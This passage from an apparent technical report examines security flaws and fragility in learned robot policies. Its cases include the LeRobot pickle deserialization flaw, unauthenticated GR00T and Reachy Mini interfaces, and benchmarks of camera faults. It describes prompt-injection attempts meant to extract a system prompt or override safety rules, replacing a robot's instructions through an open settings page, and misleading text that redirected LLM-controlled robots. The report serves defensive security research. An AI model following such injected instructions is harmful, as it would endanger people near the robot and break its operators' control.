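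Robots also rarely use raw measurements. A camera node may crop an image, correct the lens distortion and shrink it before passing it to the policy, and any of these steps invalidates the sensor's original signature. The policy node would have to receive the raw image and process it itself, or trust the program that processed it. Commands, by contrast, come from software, so they have no sensor signature to check.

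Even a perfect signature at the sensor covers only what the sensor detected. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that someone can deceive a camera by changing the scene, for example with a misleading sign. A camera mount accidentally knocked out of position has a similar effect. In both cases, the sensor correctly signs an image that leads the robot to a wrong conclusion.

### Comparison with an independent sensor

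The easiest way to look for false readings is to check whether they are physically plausible, as Sakib and colleagues recommend subscribers do. If a joint can turn only three radians either way, a reading of 90 is clearly wrong and may well be in degrees. But a reading of 2 would pass even if the driver sent it in degrees.

Deliberately falsified data is harder to catch in this way. Shen and colleagues tested fabricated joint readings against four checks, with 100 trials of each:

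| What the check examined | Trials in which fabricated data passed |
|---|---|
| Whether readings stayed within normal limits | 98% |
| Whether reported speeds matched changes in position | 100% |
| Whether small movements of different joints were related as in a real arm | 95% |
| Whether readings followed the normal pattern over time | 87% |

All four checks used data from the same source, so someone who controlled that source could make the readings agree. Shen and colleagues assumed that the receiver had no independent, trusted sensor watching the robot, so their results provide little evidence about how well comparing the readings with such a sensor would work.

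Such a comparison can also reveal accidental errors. One bug in the study by Chen and colleagues made a wheeled robot's controller calculate its turning speed with the wrong sign, which corrupted the robot's position estimate. The two values could agree and still both be wrong. A gyroscope, which measures rotation directly, would show the robot turning left while the controller reported a right turn.

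The second sensor has to be independent of the first in practice. Two cameras can share a faulty driver, and a technician may have calibrated both with the same wrong measurement. If the two sensors disagree, the robot cannot tell which is right without further evidence, so it may have to stop.

Developers also have to decide how much disagreement to allow, because two sensors never match exactly. If two cameras normally place the cube within one centimetre of each other, an alarm set at three centimetres will rarely go off by mistake, but it will miss a two-centimetre error, which might be enough for the arm to push the cube off course. Checking every live camera feed in a setting such as a warehouse is also too expensive, according to Shen and colleagues.

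The comparison is harder to set up with a learned policy. Many VLAs publish no estimate of the cube's position, so the team would need a separate program to locate the cube in the policy's images before comparing that position with a second camera's measurement.

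## How exposed are the servers that run learned policies?

Nobody appears to have counted how many policy servers are reachable, so the evidence comes from individual cases. LeRobot's policy server, at least up to version 0.5.1, accepted requests from anyone who could reach it, and a flaw let those callers run their own code on it. One developer found that NVIDIA's server for its GR00T policies also has no login by default. Researchers changed the behaviour of a small social robot through an open settings page after failing to do so by talking to it.

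### Why the policy runs on another computer

Large policies need a lot of graphics memory, so owners usually run them on a desktop machine or a rented server. According to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference*, the guide to LeRobot's policy server, π0 takes up 14 GB while it runs, and SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, takes about 2 GB. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), a release announcement, lists about 12 GB for MolmoAct2, a newer VLA, and 24 to 32 GB for LingBot-VA, which predicts video as well as actions.

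LeRobot's client sends its observations to the policy server as a stream, because several high-resolution images together usually exceed the size limit for a single message. The server converts the observations into the form the policy expects before running it.

To save computing time, the server skips an observation if the robot's joints have barely moved since the last one it used. Hugging Face acknowledges that this comparison does not detect changes in the scene. If someone slides a cube across the table while the arm is still, the server may skip the new image unless the client has marked it as required.

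With asynchronous inference, the client requests a new chunk when its queue falls to a set fraction g of the chunk length H. If the robot performs f actions a second and a new chunk takes t seconds to arrive, the robot never has to wait as long as

g × H / f ≥ t.

With a chunk of 50 actions, a threshold of one half and 30 actions a second, the 25 actions left at the threshold last 0.83 seconds. Hugging Face measured round trips of less than 0.1 seconds with SmolVLA on a local network and a powerful desktop graphics card, so the queue would rarely run out. If the server stopped responding, the arm could continue executing queued actions for up to 1.7 seconds.

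Hugging Face measured the twofold speed-up in task completion in its own tests with SmolVLA. The speed-up comes from computing while the robot moves, which does not require a second computer. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes a newer tool that can prepare action chunks in the background of the same program. If the robot is plugged into a computer with enough graphics memory, a team can therefore avoid waiting for each chunk without opening a policy server to the network.

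Many teams will still need the server. *Async Inference*, part of the documentation from robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends it for slow VLAs such as π0.

### The LeRobot flaw

According to NVD, the flaw, CVE-2026-25874, combined three weaknesses: the policy server did not authenticate its callers, the connection was not encrypted, and LeRobot decoded the data it received with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

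Loading pickled data can run code that the sender put in it, because pickle describes how to rebuild Python objects, whereas most data formats describe only values such as numbers and text. LeRobot's server loaded pickled data sent over the network, so anyone who could reach the server could take over the computer it ran on. The client on the robot decoded the server's replies the same way, so a hostile server could also run code on the robot's computer.

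VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 in its advisory, *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*. Resecurity, another security company, cited by The Hacker News, warned that policy servers often run with high privileges and have access to internal networks, datasets and expensive computing hardware. An intruder could steal passwords and model files and interfere with connected robots.

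A user's exposure depended on where the server was listening. The examples in Hugging Face's guide start a server that accepts connections only from its own machine, so a hobbyist who followed them and ran both programs on one laptop was not exposed to strangers on the network. The guide also offers to show users how to connect "even over the network" but contains no security warning. The score of 9.3 is reasonable for a server on a shared network but too high for one used only within a laptop.

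LeRobot had a similar problem earlier. GCVE's *huggingface LeRobot ZeroMQ Socket lekiwi_remote.py missing authentication* (2025) describes a medium-severity flaw in the remote-control connection of LeKiwi, a low-cost wheeled robot. In LeRobot versions up to 0.3.3, the connection accepted unauthenticated messages from the local network. According to the record, the vendor did not respond to an early message about the disclosure.

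A researcher using the name "chenpinji" reported the more serious flaw in December 2025, and the LeRobot team acknowledged the risk in January 2026. The team said that the original implementation was "more experimental" and that this part of the code needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, wrote that deployment security had not been a strong focus because LeRobot had so far been "primarily a research and prototyping tool". He promised closer attention to security as more people used LeRobot in production.

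Valentin Lobstein, a researcher at VulnCheck, found the same flaw independently and confirmed it on version 0.4.3. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official CVE record, gives 27 February as the date the flaw became public, although the record itself appeared on 23 April. Lobstein published further details in April, when there was still no fix.

Lobstein pointed out that Hugging Face had itself created a safer format, Safetensors, because pickle is dangerous for machine-learning data. The LeRobot code contained comments that made an automated security checker skip the lines that used pickle. Whoever added them had probably seen the warning and considered the risk acceptable in an experiment.

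### Has Hugging Face fixed it?

VulnCheck's advisory lists a fix as planned for version 0.6.0, which Hugging Face released on 7 July 2026. Hugging Face did not mention the flaw in its announcement, but it also left out hundreds of bug fixes included in the release.

The public databases do not show whether releases after 0.5.1 fix the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version and names no fixed version. OSV updated the entry nine days after the release of 0.6.0, but it takes its version numbers from the official CVE record, which was last changed in June, before that release. Hugging Face published version 0.7.0 in November, and its download page does not mention the flaw.

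It is therefore unconfirmed whether any release contains the fix. Teams using the policy server should check how their installed version decodes incoming data, or ask the maintainers, before connecting the server to a shared network.

Fixing the flaw in MITRE's record might still leave the server open. MITRE classifies it only as unsafe decoding of untrusted data, not as missing authentication. If the maintainers replaced pickle and changed nothing else, an unauthenticated client could no longer run code through it but could still send the server requests. The client could also choose which policy the server runs, because LeRobot's server starts without one and loads whichever policy the client names when it connects.

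There is no public evidence that anyone has used the flaw in an attack. CISA assessed the flaw the day after the record appeared and listed only a published demonstration. It also judged that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected software. That assessment dates from April, and an attack on a university's graphics server might never become public.

### NVIDIA's GR00T server

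GR00T N1.7 is an open VLA for humanoid robots that NVIDIA released in 2026. Developers usually run it on a separate machine with a GPU, and a client on the robot requests actions from it. Prasetya reports in *Secure GR00T N1.7's Unauthenticated Policy Port* that the server, when started with its default settings, listened on every network interface, did not authenticate callers and did not encrypt its messages. The server displays its listening address on screen as it starts, but Prasetya thinks most users overlook it.

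Prasetya describes checking this by running NVIDIA's own evaluation program on a second computer. The program sent sample observations to the server and received predicted actions without having to identify itself.

Prasetya calls the connection "a remote control for a body", which is more than the test showed. The server returns actions to the computer that requested them, and a robot moves only when its own client receives actions and executes them. Someone who sends requests can use the owner's graphics processor and may slow down the replies to the robot, but this does not let them steer it. The lack of encryption is a greater risk to the robot, because someone who controls the network between the server and the client could read the camera images or change the actions on their way back.

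GR00T's server uses msgpack, a compact format for plain data, and Prasetya does not report that a caller could run code on it. In that respect, it looks safer than LeRobot's server. But its default exposes it to the whole network, while LeRobot's examples keep the server on one machine.

This is one developer's account, and NVIDIA may have changed the defaults since. But Prasetya also notes that in May 2026 NVIDIA published instructions for running N1.7 on a real humanoid robot, Unitree's G1. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre had found that the G1's internal messages were unencrypted.

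LeRobot 0.6.0 can run GR00T N1.7 too, so two robots with the same policy may have different weaknesses depending on which software serves it. Another common choice is openpi, Physical Intelligence's open-source software for running π0. There seems to be no public security advisory about its server, but that may only mean nobody has examined it closely.

### Changing a robot's instructions

Reachy Mini is a small social robot from Pollen Robotics with a camera, microphones, a speaker and a movable head. A large language model (LLM) in the cloud conducts its conversations, following written instructions called the system prompt. The owner can change these instructions, which Pollen calls a personality, on a web page.

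In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) first tried to manipulate the Lite version of the robot through conversation. They wrote eleven prompt injections, which are messages meant to make a model disregard its instructions. These were meant, for example, to make the model accept a false identity, reveal its system prompt or ignore its safety rules.

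The team counted all eleven attempts as failures. That is slightly generous to the model, which in one attempt saved a false claim that the user was an administrator, though it did nothing unauthorised as a result. The team also cautions that eleven handwritten prompts are a small test compared with automated methods, which can try many more.

The researchers then used the settings page instead of the conversation. The page had no login, and any device on the network could reach it whenever the owner started the program with the web interface on. The researchers replaced the robot's instructions twice, once from the computer that ran the robot and once from another device on the same network. Each change took less than two seconds, and the robot began answering in French after the first and in Spanish after the second. The researchers rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium severity.

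The model's resistance to manipulation did not help, because the new instructions arrived the same way as its legitimate ones, and it followed them. This is the same trust-the-producer design, applied to a system prompt instead of a camera image.

An outside web page could also save a new personality if someone on the network opened it in a browser. The page could not make the robot use that personality, because the browser blocked the request to switch to it.

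Akingbola and colleagues found another rule that only the model enforced. The description of the robot's memory tool includes an instruction not to save sensitive data. When the researchers bypassed the model and wrote to the memory directly, the software accepted a Wi-Fi password, a home address, a medical diagnosis and part of a payment card number.

The researchers warn that an intruder could use such a robot to spy on people through its camera or to persuade a care-home resident to do something harmful, but they tested neither. The study covered one robot and one version of the software, and the test from the second device would have failed on a Wi-Fi network that stops its devices from communicating with each other. The researchers reported the flaw privately to Pollen Robotics before submitting their paper, which does not mention a fix.

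Reachy Mini's model holds conversations and calls software tools, unlike a VLA that outputs joint movements. But a VLA also receives a written instruction, such as "push the cube to the left". If the program that supplies the instruction has an open settings page, someone on the network could change the robot's task without touching the camera or the policy.

### The survey of 59 repositories

To find out whether other developers had made the same mistake, Akingbola and colleagues searched GitHub for robot projects that used an LLM and a popular tool for building web interfaces (Gradio, FastAPI or Streamlit). They inspected 59 repositories by hand.

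| Stage of the survey | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Examined | 59 |
| Confirmed as real robot or embodied-agent applications | 12 |
| Still available for a check of the source code | 11 |
| Let a caller change something without a login | 10 |
| Exposed through Streamlit's default settings | 1 |

The projects included a ROS 2 program for voice interaction, a robot fleet manager, and a receptionist robot. Anyone who could reach the receptionist robot's web interface could shut it down. Another project accepted motor commands without a login and relayed them over Bluetooth.

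The researchers stress that these were hobby and student projects, so the result does not measure how many commercial robots are vulnerable. The sample is also small. The "11 out of 11" result covers only the applications they could check, of the 59 they started with.

A missing login is also less serious if the program accepts connections only from its own machine, as Gradio and FastAPI do by default. Streamlit listens on every network interface by default. The survey is better evidence that developers rarely add a login to this kind of software than that strangers can reach most of it.

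### Is this the ROS pattern again?

Palma's explanation for LeRobot closely resembles the one Tellex gave for ROS in 2018. In both cases, developers built a tool for researchers and left security for later or for someone else, and people then used the tool outside the laboratory.

Akingbola and colleagues call this a "deployment gap" and cite ROS as an earlier example. In their account, a developer opens a program to the local network to make testing easier, and a company then ships the program without a security review. An intruder can eventually influence a physical robot that people trust.

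| Software | Where it listens | Login | What was demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeRobot policy server, up to version 0.5.1 | Its own machine in the official examples; the network if the user chooses | None | Running code on the server |
| GR00T N1.7 server | The whole network by default | None | Getting actions from another computer |
| Reachy Mini settings page | The whole network when the web interface is on | None | Replacing the model's instructions |

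LeRobot and GR00T fit this account fairly well, because companies now recommend research software for use with robots they sell or support. Reachy Mini fits less well. Its settings page is built with Gradio, which by default accepts connections only from the same machine, but Pollen's developers overrode that default. Another service in the same program, which controls the robot's hardware, accepts only local connections. Akingbola and colleagues say the open page looks like an isolated oversight, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that the cause is structural.

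Permissive defaults are also harder to justify in policy servers than in ROS. Giving every node on a ROS robot a certificate takes work, but a policy server often has a single client, so two sets of credentials would be enough. ROS 2 users can also turn on SROS2, while Prasetya had to put a separate program in front of the GR00T server to authenticate its callers.

The assumption of a closed network is also weaker for policy servers. ROS's designers could expect most nodes to be on the robot or in the same laboratory, but a policy server is meant to let the computing happen away from the robot, perhaps on a university cluster that hundreds of people use or in a commercial data centre.

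The cases are not independent. Hugging Face owns Pollen Robotics, so LeRobot and Reachy Mini come from the same group, and The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* reports that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. All three projects may soon have one owner, which could correct their defaults much faster than the many DDS vendors could agree on a change to RTPS. These ties also mean that the cases reveal little about how other companies configure their servers.

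Third-party plugins can also connect LeRobot to ROS 2 robots. SROS2 does not cover the connection from LeRobot's policy server to the plugin. If someone tampered with the actions sent over that connection, the plugin would publish them under its own valid identity, and the motor controller would accept them as genuine.

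## What do learned policies do when their inputs are wrong?

Many learned policies fail after changes that would barely affect a person's performance. On a real robot arm, moving the camera 15 degrees around the robot's base cut the success rates of two well-known VLAs from about 64% to about 15%. The best recent models handle simulated changes in lighting, wording and starting pose much better, but they still fail most of the time when camera images are late or frozen.

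Open middleware creates more ways for wrong data to reach a policy that handles it badly, so the two weaknesses could be riskier together than either is alone. Researchers have mostly tested them separately. One exception is a study of ROS 2 robots controlled by language models, but it was done only in simulation.

### Ten thousand variants of familiar tasks

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm performs 40 tabletop tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate. Several VLAs succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but the standard test barely varies the conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one condition at a time and built a new benchmark of 10,030 variants along seven axes.

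The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for three of the ten models in their initial tests. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the arm's wrist.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
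| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

Changes to camera position and starting pose hurt performance the most. The camera changes ranged from turning the camera 2 degrees to doubling its distance from the scene. Bumping a camera mount causes a change at the small end of that range, so π0's 15.8% probably overstates the effect of a bump.

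On a real robot, several things may change at once. Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, repeating each test 2,000 times. Two changes together generally hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict.

### Newer models

*ΔWAM* (October 2026) includes results for π0.5, the successor to π0. It covers LIBERO-Plus and a second simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots.

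| What changed | π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus (%) | π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| Camera position | 75.4 | 45.6 |
| Starting pose | 77.5 | 27.6 |
| Wording | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Lighting | 96.9 | 49.6 |
| Background | 94.6 | 71.7 |
| Image noise | 89.7 | 64.9 |
| Object layout | 85.7 | 56.8 |
| Average over all variants | 85.7 | 58.6 |

On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scores much higher than π0, which averaged 53.6% in the same comparison. Changes in lighting had no effect on π0.5's score there, but they lowered its score on the two-armed tasks by almost 29 percentage points. A team therefore can't assume that a policy with a good robustness score on one benchmark will be robust on the team's own robot.

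The setup affects results even when the model and benchmark are the same. *ΔWAM* lists a rerun of π0 that succeeded in 61.0% of the variants with a moved camera, compared with 13.8% in the original run. The study's own policy has the highest overall score on LIBERO-Plus, 87.8%, but this is hard to reconcile with the average of its seven separate scores, which is about 83%.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports a less ambiguous result. ABot-M0, a VLA trained only on the standard LIBERO tasks, succeeded in 96.75% of standard attempts but in 8,027 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants (80%), so its failure rate rose from about 3% to 20%.

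### Memorised positions and unused instructions

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, but this may not mean that the models understand language well. When Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

When the instruction then named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. An attacker would find it difficult to misdirect such a robot by tampering with its instructions, but its owner could not use them to give it a different task either.

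Some policies also seem to memorise where objects usually are. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to 22% when researchers moved the target object and put another object in its usual place. When the extra object had the same colour as the target but stood elsewhere, π0.5 still succeeded in 93% of attempts.

On a real Franka arm, π0.5 succeeded every time in the normal scene. With another object in the target's usual place, it succeeded in one of ten attempts at a pick-and-place task and none of ten at a simpler moving task. The camera images were correct and up to date in these tests, so a policy can fail even when the middleware works correctly.

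### Moved cameras and changed lighting on real robots

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest hardware evidence on camera position. It tested π0 and GR00T N1.7 on a Franka arm with five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. Each policy received images from one camera, which the researchers moved around the robot's base in 5-degree steps.

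| Camera moved by | π0 (%) | GR00T N1.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| 5° | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| 10° | 39.3 | 35.7 |
| 15° | 16.0 | 14.7 |

Each percentage is based on 300 attempts, far more than in most tests on real robots. If the camera were one metre from the base, 5 degrees would move it about 9 centimetres and 15 degrees about 26. A knocked mount could easily cause the smaller shift. That shift lowered each policy's success rate by 10 to 13 percentage points, even though the policies had trained with images from five camera positions.

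Evidence on lighting is thinner. *ΔWAM* reports a real-robot task in which π0.5 moved ingredients with a robotic hand. The policy scored 0.73 out of 1 for progress in normal light, 0.53 in red light and 0.10 in green light. A new background also reduced its score to 0.10. Each condition had only three trials, so these scores could change a good deal in a larger test.

### Late, frozen and missing images

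*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus, which change what the camera shows, still deliver every frame. Middleware and camera drivers can deliver images late, repeat old ones or stop sending any.

*LIBERO-VPro* tests six policies on these faults in about 196,000 simulated attempts. The researchers delayed or froze the feed from one of two cameras, or replayed its old images, while the other camera worked normally. π0.5's average success rate fell from 97.2% to 20.5%. The most resistant policy, LingBot-VA, had a rate of 34.5%.

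Some tasks tolerate a delay. When the researchers delayed the scene camera by one planning cycle on the real Franka arm, π0.5 succeeded in two of ten pick-and-place attempts, down from ten, but still completed all ten attempts at the simpler moving task. A second policy, LaWAM, lost about half or more of its successes on both tasks.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares black images with frozen ones in simulation. It also reports what the arm did in failed attempts, which matters more for safety than the success rate. The table covers 150 attempts per condition, and the policies also received the robot's joint or gripper state.

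| Fault from the start of the attempt | π0.5 success (%) | GR00T success (%) | π0.5 moved another object (%) | π0.5 pressed hard on something (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 44.7 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 7.3 | 39.3 | 36.7 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 |

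"Pressed hard" means a contact force above 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, for at least a quarter of a second. Frozen images led to hard pressing in more than a third of attempts, while black images almost never did. The size of the movements does not explain this difference, because all four faults made π0.5's commanded movements smaller on average, and a frozen wrist camera reduced them slightly more than a black one.

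Frozen images also took time to have an effect. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands in the first second closely matched those produced with a working camera. Between about 2.5 and 4 seconds, the direction of movement was almost unrelated to the correct one. An engineer watching the robot might see nothing unusual until the arm was well off course.

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in ten out of ten trials with normal camera images, nine with the scene camera black, and five with the scene camera frozen. It never succeeded when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it should not have, so completing the task does not mean the arm moved safely.

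These results differ sharply from the Franka tests, where π0.5 succeeded in only one of twenty attempts across both tasks when the scene camera's image was black. The robots, tasks and training differed, and each condition had only ten trials. A team would have to test its own robot to find out which camera its policy depends on.

### A worked example of a frozen camera

Suppose the cube-pushing robot's policy issues chunks of 50 actions and the arm executes all of them at 30 actions a second. The arm moves at 0.25 metres a second. These numbers are illustrative. Each chunk then lasts

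50 / 30 ≈ 1.67 seconds,

and the arm travels

0.25 × 1.67 ≈ 0.42 metres.

If the camera feed freezes just after the policy has received an image, the first chunk is as good as usual. The policy computes the next chunk from the same image, which still shows the arm at its starting point and the cube unmoved. A policy that relies mainly on the image may command a second push like the first. After two chunks, the arm could have travelled 0.83 metres and hit whatever is behind the cube.

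Executing fewer actions from each chunk would not solve this. If the arm executed only five, it would travel about 4 centimetres before the policy used another image. That would help if someone moved the cube while the camera was working, but with a frozen feed the next image would be the same. The simulated policies in the study by Suh and colleagues computed new actions every 0.25 or 0.4 seconds but still failed in nearly every attempt when the feed was frozen from the start.

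ROS 2 gives no warning when images stop arriving unless a developer has set a deadline. Even then, the deadline will not help if the driver keeps republishing its last image. The policy may also receive live joint positions, which show that the arm has moved while the image still shows it in its old position.

A hand-designed controller might handle this particular fault better. It could calculate the cube's position once, plan a path to it and use the joint sensors to tell when the arm had arrived. The push would then succeed without another image unless somebody moved the cube, in which case the arm would push at an empty spot.

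### How a hand-designed estimator rejects a bad reading

Hand-designed systems can also discard implausible readings. For example, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking position, uses the robot's last known position and its movement to predict where it should be, then compares each new reading with that prediction.

Suppose a reading is 2 metres from the prediction and the expected error, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction and the sensor, is 0.5 metres. The estimator divides one by the other and squares the result:

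(2 / 0.5)² = 16.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 99% of good readings give a value below 6.63. The estimator therefore discards this reading and continues with its prediction. With an expected error of 0.5 metres, the limit corresponds to a difference of about 1.3 metres.

A typical VLA produces actions for any image in the right format, however different that image is from its training data. Developers can add failure detectors and motion limits, but these are programs separate from the VLA.

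The comparison can be unfair to VLAs, since many hand-designed systems have no such check either. A check of this kind can also miss a slow drift. Suppose a faulty sensor's error grows by 1 centimetre with each reading, and the estimator moves its position a fifth of the way towards every reading it accepts. The gap between reading and prediction settles at about

1 / 0.2 = 5 centimetres,

far below the limit of 1.3 metres. After 200 readings, the sensor is wrong by 2 metres and the estimator has followed it almost all the way. The same error would have failed the check if it had appeared all at once.

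The check can also reject correct readings. If somebody picks up a wheeled robot and puts it down 3 metres away, the estimator's prediction is wrong, so the next accurate reading looks implausible. Designers usually need a way to reset the estimate, such as accepting the new position after many consistent readings.

### Deliberate interference

Someone can interfere with a learned policy before the robot is switched on, for example by altering the training data, or while it is running, with misleading images or text. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a single error can affect a whole sequence of actions. Each wrong movement changes the next image, which may then look even less like the training data.

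*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026. Attacks can make a robot choose the wrong object, drift off course, move dangerously or freeze. Most of the attack research concerned perception and the link between a model and the robot's actions, and comparatively little concerned middleware and networks. The survey counts papers, so it does not show how often anyone attacks robots in practice.

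Gong and colleagues classify risks by where they start, because the harm often appears elsewhere. For example, a compromised cloud service can send false information to a model, which then outputs a harmful movement. They also cite Robey and colleagues, who got robots controlled by language models, including a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Unitree Go2, to carry out harmful actions.

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested language models together with ROS 2. Five models took turns controlling a simulated TurtleBot with SROS2 off. Each model chose from a short list of commands, which ordinary code converted into wheel movements, so the study did not test a VLA.

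Misleading text sent the robot to the wrong place in 83.5% of runs, averaged over the five models and three kinds of text. Two models never failed with one kind but failed every time with the other two. Model size did not predict failure, since a model with about 4 billion parameters and one with 70 billion both failed in every run.

A text filter stopped all the known patterns but missed about 10% of 570 disguised attempts. Some of the misleading instructions also worked when they reached the robot through speech recognition instead of as text.

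In a separate test, Dorzhiev gave one model false distance readings in 90 runs. In 30 runs the robot turned away from an obstacle that did not exist, and in the other 60 it stopped. A conventional obstacle-avoidance program would probably have reacted similarly in most of these runs, since the false data showed something directly in front of the robot. But in 30 of the runs where the robot stopped, even the false data showed a clear path ahead.

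Stopping is often a robot's safest error, though it could block a corridor or interrupt a delivery. In the test, a program supplied the readings directly, with no live simulated sensor, so the test does not show how the model would handle a mix of false and genuine data.

Dorzhiev says SROS2 would have kept an unauthorised program from sending the false readings. It would not have prevented the robot from reading a misleading sign through its own authorised camera.

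### Robust training and extra sensors

Training on more varied data can make a policy much less fragile. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its average success rate across LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera, the success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process generated the training data and the test variants, so the gain might be smaller for unanticipated changes.

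*RobustVLA* (2025) tested 17 kinds of disturbance and found that policies were most fragile when the actions themselves were disturbed. Its training method, which includes noisy actions as well as altered inputs, outperformed π0 by 65.6% in success rate on a real FR5 arm after 25 demonstrations. Action noise can arise after the policy has produced its output, for example if a network fault corrupts a command.

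Li, Jiang and colleagues changed the design of the policy instead. Their version predicts movements relative to the camera and separately estimates where the camera is. With the camera moved by 15 degrees, this design raised π0's success rate from 16.0% to 29.3% and GR00T's from 14.7% to 33.0%. Both still failed about two-thirds of the time, which is too often for a robot to be of much use. The new design also did better with the camera in its usual place, so part of the gain was unrelated to robustness.

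A second camera helps with some faults. When the scene camera was moved in the tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist camera in its experiments because that camera's unaffected images would have made it harder to judge how well the policy handled a moved scene camera.

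Joint or gripper readings can help too. On the WidowX arm, with a black image from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded nine times out of ten when it received the robot's state and never without it.

Learned policies do not reliably resolve conflicts between their sensors. In tests on a Franka arm, *LIBERO-VPro* hid the target in the scene camera's images while the wrist camera still showed it. π0.5 succeeded in three of twenty attempts across two tasks, and LaWAM succeeded in none.

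Some remedies for faulty images have side effects. Suh and colleagues replaced the features a policy extracts from a faulty image with averages from normal training images. With a black scene camera, this raised the success rate of π0.5 from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the arm moved other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. They also trained policies with some images blacked out, which raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53.0% but increased unwanted contact in one test with a frozen wrist camera.

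### Do open middleware and brittle policies make each other worse?

Open middleware and a brittle policy each add to the risk of harm, though neither causes the other. Middleware affects how often wrong data reaches the policy, and the policy affects how often that data leads to harm.

These two effects multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an open network doubles the number of wrong inputs, and a brittle policy is three times as likely as a hand-designed controller to turn a wrong input into a collision. The robot would then have six times as many collisions from wrong inputs as one with a hand-designed controller on a closed network. This calculation assumes that the policy and the controller face similar faults.

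The evidence covers some parts of this argument better than others:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| With SROS2 off, another program can supply false readings and a language model will act on them | Dorzhiev tested both together | Simulation |
| Late, frozen or missing images make a VLA fail | *LIBERO-VPro* and Suh and colleagues tested this by introducing the faults on purpose | Simulation and real arms |
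| ROS 2's default settings let stale images reach a VLA, which then fails | Inferred from ROS 2's documentation and the camera tests | Separate studies |
| A stranger on the network falsifies a VLA's images and causes a collision | Inferred from robot security research and the camera tests | Separate studies |

The last step matters less than it may seem on a robot with default settings. A stranger who can publish false images can usually publish arm commands too, and Dorzhiev acknowledges the same about commands to the simulated robot's wheels. A hand-designed controller would not protect against such commands, so the policy's brittleness adds little to the danger.

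A policy's brittleness matters more once a team has enabled SROS2. If the camera driver has permission to publish only images, an intruder who takes it over can move the arm only by misleading the policy. Similarly, a driver that freezes by accident sends no motor commands, so whether the arm hits something depends on how the policy responds to the old image.

A direct test would run a VLA and a hand-designed controller on the same arm, both with ROS 2's default settings and with SROS2, deadlines and timestamp checks in place. Researchers would introduce identical faults in all four combinations and count collisions as well as failed tasks. If the protections prevented many more collisions with the VLA than with the hand-designed controller, that would support the claim. Dorzhiev's experiment covers only one combination, a learned model with security off.

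## What can stop a bad command before the robot moves?

A robot can have several checks between its policy and its motors. The first discard old or impossible messages, later checks limit how the joints move, and the last is a stop circuit that works without ROS. ROS 2 packages supply some of these checks, but a team usually has to configure them. Many checks also use the same data as the policy, so one false reading can defeat several at once.

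### Old and out-of-range messages

A node can check a message's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time. Suppose the cube-pushing arm moves at 0.25 metres a second and the team will accept 5 centimetres of movement based on outdated information. The node should then discard anything older than

0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 seconds.

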